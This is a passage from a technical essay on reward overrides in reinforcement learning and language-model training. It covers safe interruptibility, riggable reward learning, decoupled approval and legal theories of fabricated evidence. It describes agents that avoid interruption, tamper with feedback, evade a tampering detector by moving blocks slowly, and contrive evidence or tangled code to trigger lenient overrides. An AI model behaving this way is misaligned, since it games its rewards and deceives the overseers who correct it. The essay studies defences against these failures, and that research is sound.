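Another way to remove the payoff is to choose a learning algorithm that does not respond to interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers made the outside work more valuable. Orseau and Armstrong want it to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

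Whether it does so depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the estimated value of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, they move the estimate toward different targets, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

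Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available in the next situation, whatever the robot actually does there, so a person overriding the next action doesn't change the update. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so a forced action lowers the estimate for whatever led to it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the best uninterrupted behaviour if interruptions leave enough room for exploration. They also prove that Sarsa may not converge to it, and they fix Sarsa by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

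*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the equation it solves. Q-learning ignores them, and the usual explanation is that it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But a repaired version of Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores overrides. Methods that directly maximise the total reward they receive adapt to overrides completely. They can learn to steer toward situations with less oversight, or to shape their behaviour so that it does not set off a constraint.

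GRPO and other policy gradient methods follow an estimate of the reward that training actually gives, so here they count among the methods that adapt. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. They also warned that removing interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce a bias, and this problem later appeared in the masking experiments.

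Switching a language model to Q-learning would not solve the problem either. The proof assumes that the reward function is correct, and it covers interventions that replace the agent's actions but leave that function unchanged. An override channel replaces the reward because the designers suspect that it is wrong. Q-learning would treat a fallback score of 0.6 for tangled code like any other reward, and would come to prefer tangled code wherever the alternatives were worth less. Its indifference would help only with overrides in which a person takes over the next steps of a task and the scoring rule doesn't change.

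### Assuming the worst about unscored outputs

In monitored decision processes, Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst about any reward that exploration never reveals. This rule needs no estimate of what complying is worth. They prove that their algorithm approaches the policy with the best guaranteed result, even if some rewards stay hidden forever. In their benchmark tasks, it also learned faster than an earlier algorithm for these processes.

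For an override channel, the rule would give a masked output the lowest score that the specified objective can assign. The fallback $F$ is then never greater than $L$, the score of a contrived output that fails to trigger the override, so contriving outputs gives the policy no advantage at any success rate. Bhattarai and colleagues followed the same rule when they scored unreadable verdicts as 0. Unlike compensation, the rule needs no updating as the policy improves.

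Giving masked outputs the minimum reward removes the payoff from triggering an override, but it also gives the policy an incentive to avoid the trigger whenever it could earn more than the minimum. Designers could limit this incentive with an exploration step, in which they score a random sample of the masked outputs by hand and keep the minimum for kinds of output that nobody can score.

The penalty for triggering an override also depends on how masked outputs score relative to wrong answers. If both score 0, a policy that would have failed anyway loses nothing by triggering the override, so training does not discourage it from raising a doubt about a problem it can't solve. If masked outputs scored −1 and wrong answers still scored 0, a wrong answer would be the better choice, and training would teach the policy not to raise such doubts.

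## Removing the policy's influence over the evidence

Compensation changes how much reward the policy gets from an override, and the estimates it relies on go out of date as the policy improves. Designers can instead leave that reward unchanged and stop the policy from affecting whether the override happens. If a review is equally likely whatever the policy writes, the policy can't gain by trying to cause one, however much reward a review brings.

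### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. The learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function $R$ based on the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. Because this history includes the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to steer what it learns.

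The process is unriggable if it leads to the same average reward function under every policy $\pi$, meaning that

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

does not depend on $\pi$. This must also hold from any point partway through a history. Otherwise the process is riggable. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fixed rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

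$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

In the earlier example of the child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends, the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on how the parents might answer.

If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", as assumed earlier, the process is riggable because the child chooses a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the reward by one point under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

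Now suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child can't shift the average and the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the family settles it in advance.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The child learns the same thing from either of them.

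A chess example shows why making the process unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it then gets the reward for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

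Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every complete history. In the case with four equally likely families, the uninfluenceable process assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker". It swaps these weights when both would say "doctor", and uses an equal mix when they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of those two cases is the banker's reward.

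The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the theorem does not solve the chess problem. The agent would still swap and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process protects designers only if they would endorse both the facts that determine the reward and the rule that connects those facts to it.

### Using the evidence another policy would have produced

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward written in an envelope. The agent can't affect what someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the reward in an hour, the agent can write its own first. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no influence. It can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what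 would otherwise have been there.

Formally, the designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and use the reward functions that would have resulted from following it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

They tested this with Q-learning in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gets the average of the two reward functions. The default policy walks to the mother, so the counterfactual agent takes her answer as correct. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks.

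| Possible answers | Ordinary agent: reward by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent: correct reward | Counterfactual agent: correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to collect an answer that was certain from the start. In the second, it avoids both parents because either answer would reduce the value of the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. The mother's answer is correct by definition in this experiment, so the results show the harm that influence can cause but not how to choose a good default policy.

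The choice of default policy determines which objective a counterfactual agent pursues. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a gridworld where the reward wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it to favour diamonds. The agent can also change the reward settings itself, and one that maximises its observed reward makes both objects valuable and collects both. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there can predict the correction, so it collects diamonds. If the default policy never went near the user, the counterfactual reward would still favour rocks.

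### Which override channels are riggable

Let $p_\pi$ be the probability that outputs from policy $\pi$ trigger an override. On average, training then applies the objective

$$(1-p_\pi)\,r+p_\pi f$$

where $r$ is the specified objective and $f$ the fallback. If these differ, the channel is riggable whenever $p_\pi$ depends on the policy. That covers nearly every channel that measures evidence on the policy's own outputs. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

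A quota removes some of this influence. Suppose training always masks the 5 most disputed answers in every 100, so the policy can't change the override rate. If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong and disputes are unrelated to quality, an average of one wrong answer goes unpenalized. If the policy learns to make its wrong answers the most disputed, five go unpenalized. As in the chess example, fixing the average still lets the policy influence which cases benefit.

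An override would be uninfluenceable if, for example, engineers inspected the tests before training and listed the tasks whose tests should be ignored, because the policy's later outputs could not add a task to the list.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval keeps collecting feedback during training, but separates the action that can corrupt the feedback from the action that the feedback reinforces. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent maximises the rating one step at a time.

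At each step, the policy-gradient version does the following:

1. In the current state $s$, the policy samples an action $a$ to carry out.
2. It independently samples a second action $k$, the query, from the same probabilities.
3. The agent carries out $a$, which may interfere with the feedback.
4. The supervisor rates $k$, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d$.
5. The update multiplies $\tilde d$ by $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, so it changes the probability of $k$ according to the rating.

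Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to any rating returned. The policy picks each action half the time. In ordinary training, the honest action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 10, so tampering becomes more likely. With decoupling, half of all ratings include the extra 10, whichever action is the query. The honest action then averages 6 and the tampering action averages 5, which restores the correct difference of 1.

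The proof generalises this example. If corruption adds an amount $c$ that does not depend on the query, the expected update gains an extra term equal to the average of $c$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$. The second average is always zero because probabilities sum to one.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and an agent can push or throw the blocks. The best strategy is to gather small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large one worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

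| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

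Most of the improvement over standard training came from having agents maximise approval one step at a time, before decoupling. These agents had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The results average only two training runs per agent, but most tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people could supply them.

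The agent with the detector received a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability exceeded 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had been kept out of the detector's training. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. This agent was evading a detector rather than seeking a trigger, but the result shows that a detector's accuracy before an agent trains against it is weak evidence that it will remain accurate. When the feedback was out of the agent's reach, adding the same detector reduced tampering from 6% to 2%.

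The guarantee assumes that approval is accurate and that corruption raises the rating of every query equally. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own rating. Tangled code does this because it confuses whoever reviews it, whichever program the policy carried out. Decoupling should therefore help more against a coding agent that breaks the test environment for every program than against one whose programs are hard to read.

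A threshold causes a further problem because it can turn equal corruption of the evidence into unequal rewards. If the threshold is 0.5, adding 0.2 to the disagreement score of every answer moves an answer at 0.4 over it but leaves one at 0.2 below it.

### Splitting a group of answers

No published experiment seems to have tried decoupled approval on a language model. A version for override channels might split the answers to each prompt in half. Evidence from each half could then decide whether the override applies to the other, so that training uses every answer. Each answer's advantage would have to be calculated only from answers in its own half. Otherwise, an answer that triggered the override for the other half would change the average that training compares it with.

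The benefit appears in the gradient. Write $p$ for the probability that one half triggers the override, and $J$ for the average reward in the other half. The full gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\bigl[\bigl((1-p)\,r(y)+p\,f(y)\bigr)\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr]+\bigl(\mathbb E[f]-\mathbb E[r]\bigr)\nabla p$$

The last term rewards the policy for changing how often the override happens. If the fallback is worth 0.6 on average and the specified objective 0.1, this term pushes the trigger probability up with a weight of 0.5. Split groups drop the term because they reinforce each answer only for the reward it receives, not for the evidence it supplies.

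The first term can still favour tangled code, because whenever the override applies, a confused reviewer may give a tangled program 0.6 and a plain failure 0. Masking would avoid this by removing every answer in the affected half from the update, but the policy would then learn nothing from that half.

### Measuring evidence on a frozen model

Designers could also collect the evidence from a model that no longer changes. Before training, they could have a frozen checkpoint answer every prompt several times, then suspend the objective on the prompts where judges disagree most about its answers. This is the counterfactual construction with the checkpoint as the default policy. The search-agent training mentioned above used the same idea for abstention rewards, estimating the difficulty of questions from an earlier checkpoint. Applying the idea to overrides is an inference.

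*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests freezing on a related problem, using gridworlds and simulated robots. The agent first trains on data that contains no reward hacking. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's existing estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. The new reward affects what that copy learns but not the estimates used to score it, so a large false reward can't inflate the score.

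This method did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. A simpler version dropped the comparison and froze the reward model after the initial training. It matched training on the true reward in five tasks, but its performance collapsed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

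Discarding the rejected experiences worked better than punishing them. When Opryshko and colleagues kept them and gave them a large negative reward, the copies learned to avoid the hack, so the comparison no longer showed what the hack would do. The check also depends on the initial data. Without pretraining, the method hacked like an ordinary agent, and it would accept a hack that already scored well under its existing estimates.

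### Held-out prompts

Designers can also evaluate the current policy on prompts held out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, grading each answer with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap. The paper uses the gap only as a measurement, so using it to trigger an override would be untested.

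Held-out prompts break the link between an output and its own reward, since training never updates on the answers that supply the evidence. But $p_\pi$ would still depend on the policy, because a habit of writing tangled code would carry over to these prompts, as general habits did in the experiments by Yue and Vance.

Removing a policy's incentive to influence the evidence can be enough if its accidental influence does little harm. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls things "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a goal for, such as a person's political beliefs. It aims to remove any incentive to control them, which it notes is safe only if they are stable under unsystematic influence. A reviewer's understanding may not be stable in this way, because training a policy on difficult tasks can make its programs harder to follow even when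 confusing the reviewer is not rewarded.

The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why the missing reward matters by comparing training on a test to advertising a prize for passing it. If Bob asks strangers to translate a phrase into French without warning, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If he advertises a million pounds for saying the phrase in French, the first passer-by looks it up, so success is no longer evidence of speaking French.

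Even an unadvertised test may be weak. The post considers an objection in which only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the rest, so a pass raises the probability of alignment only to about 2%. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held in reserve. For an override channel, this suggests keeping at least one source of evidence that never affects the reward.

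### Applying an override only to later training

A delayed override changes the objective for future samples but not for the ones that triggered it. The tangled program that fails its tests would still score 0, and training would make it less likely, even if it led the designers to send later programs to review. In the payoff condition, the contrived output always gets $L$ instead of $F$. An ordinary update therefore cannot directly reinforce that output for the later leniency.

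*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this schedule in a language model. Every five training steps, an automated designer reads recent answers and their scores, diagnoses faults in the reward system and proposes changes. The program compares each proposal with the current system on the same recorded answers, and keeps the current system if none is better. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 65.7 on a role-play benchmark, compared with 60.9 before training and 59.9 after training with a fixed rubric. A model trained with the final reward system from the start scored only 60.6, so revising the rewards during training seems to have mattered.

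The policy still wrote the answers that guided the revisions. Reward hacking was less common in the main experiments than under fixed rubrics, but the experiments did not test whether a policy could steer the designer toward more lenient rewards. They therefore support delayed revision as a way to improve training, but its resistance to manufactured evidence is still an inference.

The protection is weaker if anything selects among policies over a longer period. Suppose a company trains eight copies and keeps the one with the highest final reward. A copy that triggered a lenient override early would have an advantage, even though none of its updates rewarded the trigger. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found this kind of effect in toy environments. Adding meta-learning, an outer loop that tunes the learning process, could reveal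 an incentive for an algorithm to change its future inputs. Q-learning also failed some of the paper's tests. Both the meta-learner and Q-learning passed once the researchers applied a mitigation.

Long tasks can contain the same loophole. If an agent's early steps can cause an override that makes its later steps easier, training on the total reward reinforces those early steps. To prevent this, the override would have to wait until the task ended. Alternatively, *MONA* (2025) optimises each step separately and uses an overseer's approval in place of future reward, so a step earns no reward for a later advantage that the overseer didn't foresee. This doesn't prevent hacks that work in a single step, such as confusing the overseer.

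Delay also lets a faulty objective keep shaping the policy until the change takes effect. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that updating rubrics once per pass through the data is too slow for a rapidly changing policy, and trains its rubric generator alongside the policy at every step. A long delay weakens the link between a trigger and its reward but gives ordinary reward hacking more time to develop.

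### New behaviour that independent evidence misses

Evidence that depends less on the current policy also reveals less about what that policy has learned. In the December 2025 benchmark, cheating went from very rare to routine during training, but a detector applied to the frozen starting model would still have measured a rate below 0.1%. If the designers had planned to suspend the test score once that measured rate exceeded 1%, the override would never have been triggered.

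*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) formalizes this problem. It considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the training reward under a reference policy. That condition places no limit on the true reward for actions the reference policy never takes. Likewise, a frozen model's outputs can't show how accurately an objective scores a trick the model never tries.

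Counterfactual designs can also discard genuine corrections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent built this way may ignore a real update to its reward if nobody would have made that update under the default policy. If a new kind of cheating led reviewers to reject an objective, the agent would ignore that update. Question-answering systems have a similar problem. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to such counterfactual questions because people do read the answers. If reading an answer changes the outcome, the answer describes what would have happened had nobody read it, not what actually happens.

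This tradeoff may be hard to avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight objectives for agents that can change people's preferences, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Refreshing the frozen model every few hundred steps would let designers see newer behaviour, but the policy's habits would also influence the evidence again after a delay. Wang and colleagues warn that if the judges are updated continually, the policy and its evaluator can settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

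Auditing a random sample of the current policy's outputs prevents the policy from influencing which answers a person checks, while still covering new behaviour. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the ordinary training record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also risking correct ones. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the decline. Their theory assumes that an audit reveals the true answer, but an auditor who reads the policy's work can still be misled by it, even when the selection is random.

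## Setting and auditing the threshold when evidence can be manufactured

Designers have to decide how much override evidence, whatever its source, justifies setting the objective aside. They would normally choose this threshold before training, using outputs from a model that could not yet have learned from the override. Once training changes the outputs, evidence above the same threshold can mean something quite different.

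### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose the objective is wrong for 5% of outputs. The evidence passes the threshold in 80% of those cases and, by accident, in 1% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the objective is wrong when the override triggers:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.80}{0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.01}\approx0.81$$

Suppose training raises the false-trigger rate, the share of outputs with a sound objective that trigger the override anyway, from 1% to 20%. The probability that a triggered override reflects a real fault falls to about 17%, even though the threshold is the same and the override still triggers for 80% of real faults. The share of all outputs that trigger the override rises from 5% to 23%.

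"Clear and convincing evidence", the court standard from the first section, refers to this probability, not to a score. *Clear and Convincing Evidence* (2021), a Massachusetts jury instruction, describes it as evidence that a claim is "highly likely to be true". The claim must be more than probably true but need not be almost certain.

Courts express the standard in words, but when researchers asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to put a number on it, the average was 73.4% (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*, 2016). Vars assumes 75% in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*. The table uses the judges' averages for three standards to show the highest false-trigger rate that would still meet each one in the example above.

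| Standard of proof | Judges' average | Highest false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) | 54.4% | 3.5% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 1.5% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal trials) | 90.1% | 0.5% |

The override initially meets the middle standard, but fails it once the false-trigger rate rises by about half a percentage point. The margin is small because sound cases outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so if 4.2% of sound cases trigger the override, they produce as many triggers as the real faults do.

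The judges' numbers are rough. They came from judges attending training conferences, and the answers for clear and convincing evidence had a standard deviation of 10.6 points. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would require a probability of 84% and reject the override even at its original 81%. Some judges object to using numbers, and one called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold". A training team needs a numerical threshold for its program, but it can state the probability it wants and check whether the threshold still corresponds to that probability.

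### Evidence that the parties can make

Raising the threshold, the obvious response to more false triggers, can backfire in court, as Kaplow (2012) shows in *Burden of Proof*. Under a rule such as "more likely than not", courts take people's behaviour as given and judge what probably happened, but people act with the rule in mind. If courts demand stronger evidence, people who had avoided harmless activities for fear of mistaken liability take them up again, and more harmless cases come to trial. A case that barely meets the new threshold can then be less likely to involve a harmful act than a case that barely met the old one.

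Raising an override's threshold can backfire because contrived evidence may be stronger than genuine evidence. Suppose 5% of cases are real faults, and the policy has learned to produce evidence in 10% of sound cases that is strong enough to clear either of two thresholds. The lower threshold also catches 80% of real faults and 1% of sound cases by accident, so a trigger indicates a real fault 28% of the time. The higher one catches 40% of real faults and 0.1% of sound cases by accident, and the figure drops to 17% because raising the threshold removes half of the genuine triggers but few of the false ones.

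Kaplow discusses fabrication only briefly. He thinks a very high threshold may be best where a government could fabricate evidence against its political opponents. But it is hard to tell which cases need that protection, and using a very high threshold in every case would obstruct other prosecutions, such as those for corruption. He also notes that the threshold affects how much evidence people produce. If it is higher, plaintiffs may bring fewer suits and spend more on each.

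Kaplow distinguishes legal decisions that mainly affect how people behave beforehand from those, such as approving a drug, that mainly settle what happens next. For the second kind, the threshold should depend on how much harm each type of mistake does. If a justified override gains 3 units and an unnecessary one loses 1, overriding is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fault exceeds 25%. But the policy also learns from an override how similar outputs will be treated, so overrides belong to what Kaplow calls mixed cases, where the best threshold balances both effects. How far the best threshold moves from 25%, and in which direction, depends on how easily the policy can produce stronger evidence.

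Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, discusses fabrication at length, along with the destruction and suppression of evidence. Other scholars had complained that the law is lenient about tampering and mostly forbids it in connection with a particular lawsuit, so parties move the manipulation "upstream", closer to the events that might later lead to a suit. Sanchirico replies that the complaint overlooks how trials shape people's behavior in the first place, besides discovering what happened, and that several of the apparent defects look more reasonable in that light. For shaping behavior, he emphasizes how the cost of presenting evidence depends on what actually happened. Evidence that costs more to produce for a false case than for a true one can still serve this purpose, even when everybody produces as much as they can.

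In training, too, penalties could move manipulation to an earlier step. If designers penalise comments claiming the tests are broken, training may come to favour program structures that lead a reviewer to the same conclusion. Sanchirico sees at best a fine line between tampering with evidence and legitimately producing it, and it would be just as hard to tell which of these structures were contrived.

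### Repeated attempts

A court usually hears a case once, whereas training samples many answers to the same prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of triggering the override by accident, and the chances are independent, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one trigger is

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx15\%$$

About 92% of batches of 256 answers contain at least one false trigger, so even a false-trigger rate that seems low gives training an example to reinforce at almost every step.

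It also weakens any rule that suspends the objective for a whole prompt as soon as one answer triggers the override. With the earlier numbers, a prompt with a real fault is almost certain to produce at least one trigger in 16 answers, but 15% of sound prompts also do. If any of the 16 answers triggers the override, the probability that the objective is wrong is therefore only 26%, compared with 81% when a single sampled answer triggers it.

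Requiring two triggers out of 16 brings the probability back to 83%. But if training raises the false-trigger rate to 20%, 86% of sound prompts would produce at least two triggers, and the probability would fall to 6%, barely above the 5% that the designers assumed before seeing any evidence. Requiring nine triggers out of 16 seems to solve the problem, since only about 0.15% of sound prompts would reach nine by chance at that rate.

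However, voting filters out accidental triggers much better than triggers caused by the policy's habits, because answers that one policy writes to the same prompt are not independent. If tangled code confuses the reviewer in one answer, similar code in the other fifteen probably will too. In the extreme case, where either all 16 answers trigger the override or none does, a majority vote is no better than a single answer and the probability is again 17%.

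### Making a false case unprofitable

Economists who study tests that people can game usually start with what an attempt costs. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024), a regulator announces how strong the results of a drug trial must be, and a company decides whether to pay for a trial. A risk-neutral company that knows its drug is useless won't pay if the false-pass rate (the chance that a useless drug passes) times the gain from passing is less than the cost of the trial. With a gain of 0.3 and a cost of 0.01, deterring that company requires a false-pass rate below 0.01/0.3, or about 3.3%. With the same gain and a false-pass rate of 20%, the cost would have to exceed 0.06.

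This is the earlier payoff condition, with $F-L$ as the gain and $H-L$ as the loss. The break-even rate plays much the same role as Chow's threshold for abstention.

At these prices, entering the test also shows that a company expects at least a 3.3% chance of passing. If a useless drug passes only 1% of the time, false passes can make up at most 30% of that company's expected passes. Shi and colleagues prove a tighter limit and extend it to companies that dislike risk. The inference doesn't apply to a policy that learned through drift to trigger an override, because its attempts don't depend on any estimate of whether its case is good.

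#### A passing standard above the true cutoff

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask which test is best when applicants can secretly fake their results at a cost. One of their examples is the "defeat device", which lowers a car's emissions during testing. The best test sets the passing standard above the true cutoff. Good applicants who fall short of that standard then fake their way up to it, while bad applicants find faking too expensive because they start further away.

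Suppose quality is spread evenly between −2 and 1. An applicant deserves approval at 0 or above, and approval is worth 1 to every applicant. If faking reduces an applicant's payoff by 2 per unit of quality, the passing standard should be 0.5. An applicant at 0.1 loses 0.8 by faking a score of 0.5 but gains 1 from approval, so faking is worthwhile. An applicant at −0.1 would lose 1.2, so it isn't. The applicants who pass are exactly those who deserve approval, although those below 0.5 fake their scores.

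The test gets worse as faking gets cheaper. The table applies the paper's theorem to the same example.

| Cost of faking, per unit | Passing standard | Chance of approval: deserving applicant | Chance of approval: just below the true cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 (the maximum) | 100% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 (the maximum) | 40% | 20% |
| 0 | None works | 0% | 0% |

When faking costs 0.8, an applicant just below the cutoff could meet even the highest standard at that cost and gain 1 from approval. The tester prevents this faking by approving such applicants 20% of the time without it, so they gain nothing by faking. When faking costs 0.2, the tester also has to reject most of the deserving applicants, because a higher chance of approval would lead very bad applicants to fake. When faking is free, the test provides no information, and the tester rejects everyone because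 the average applicant is bad.

In an override channel, the policy is the applicant, the override is the approval, and quality is how badly the objective misses its designers' intent. The first row suggests demanding stronger evidence than the designers need and expecting the policy to overstate its evidence even in genuine cases. The third row suggests granting an override only some of the time, even on the strongest evidence, as MicroCoder's random masking did for long answers.

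#### Testing over time

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses how hard to test at each moment. A good worker always makes an effort. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. Let $\lambda_G$ be the rate at which effort produces a pass, which leads to hiring, and $\lambda_B$ the rate at which shirking produces a fail, which leads to firing. Being hired is worth $H$ to the worker and being fired is worth $F$ (here not the fallback), while $V$ is what a bad worker currently expects. The bad worker doesn't imitate as long as

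$$\lambda_G(H-V)+\lambda_B(V-F)\le c$$

More intensive testing makes it more attractive for a bad worker to imitate a good one, and once the bad worker imitates, the test reveals nothing. The employer therefore can't learn faster than the cost of imitation allows, a limit Cetemen and Dilmé call an information budget. If good and bad hires are worth 1 and −1 to the employer, and hiring and firing are worth 1 and −1 to the worker, probation is worthwhile only if imitation costs more than four times as much as probation. Otherwise the employer should decide without testing.

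### Where these models fail for a policy in training

All three models depend on a sacrifice that a policy may not have to make. On a prompt that it would fail anyway, the policy gives up almost no reward by contriving evidence, so $H-L$ is close to zero and the false-pass rate would have to be close to zero too. A tangled program needn't take many more tokens than a plain one. Practice during training can also reduce the sacrifice, which Perez-Richet and Skreta treat as fixed.

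A very small penalty can still matter under GRPO, which magnifies small differences when the rest of the group has equal scores. A failed attempt that loses 0.01 then counts as heavily as a success that gains 0.29, so training discourages contriving evidence unless it works more than half the time. If failed attempts lose nothing, every success reinforces contriving evidence.

The models also assume that applicants know the test and respond to it optimally. A policy finds tricks by sampling, so even evidence that takes no effort to fake may stay informative until training happens to find the trick, and the theory doesn't predict when that will happen.

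Unlike Perez-Richet and Skreta's tester, designers set the rewards, so they can penalize a policy for triggering the override. They could reverse the penalty when a careful review confirms a fault, so that a genuine report would lose no reward. This would avoid much of the harm that a flat penalty does to honest reports, provided that the review can tell real faults from manufactured ones.

In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) find that if applicants only fake their attributes, the best design uses standards stricter than the true criteria and applies the tests one after another in a fixed order. If applicants actually improve, the standards should match the true criteria, and the tests should take place together. A policy under training might learn to make sound objectives look faulty, or it might get better at noticing and explaining real faults. A stricter threshold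 would be a mistake in the second case. The advice about order matters less for a single finished answer, because the policy can't change the answer between checks.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when faking is free, a tester can learn from a test only if she can observe how much applicants fake, because she can then give less weight to evidence that faking has inflated. Training teams can try something similar, since they can log every output and keep a copy of the model they started with.

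### Comparing trigger rates with the starting model

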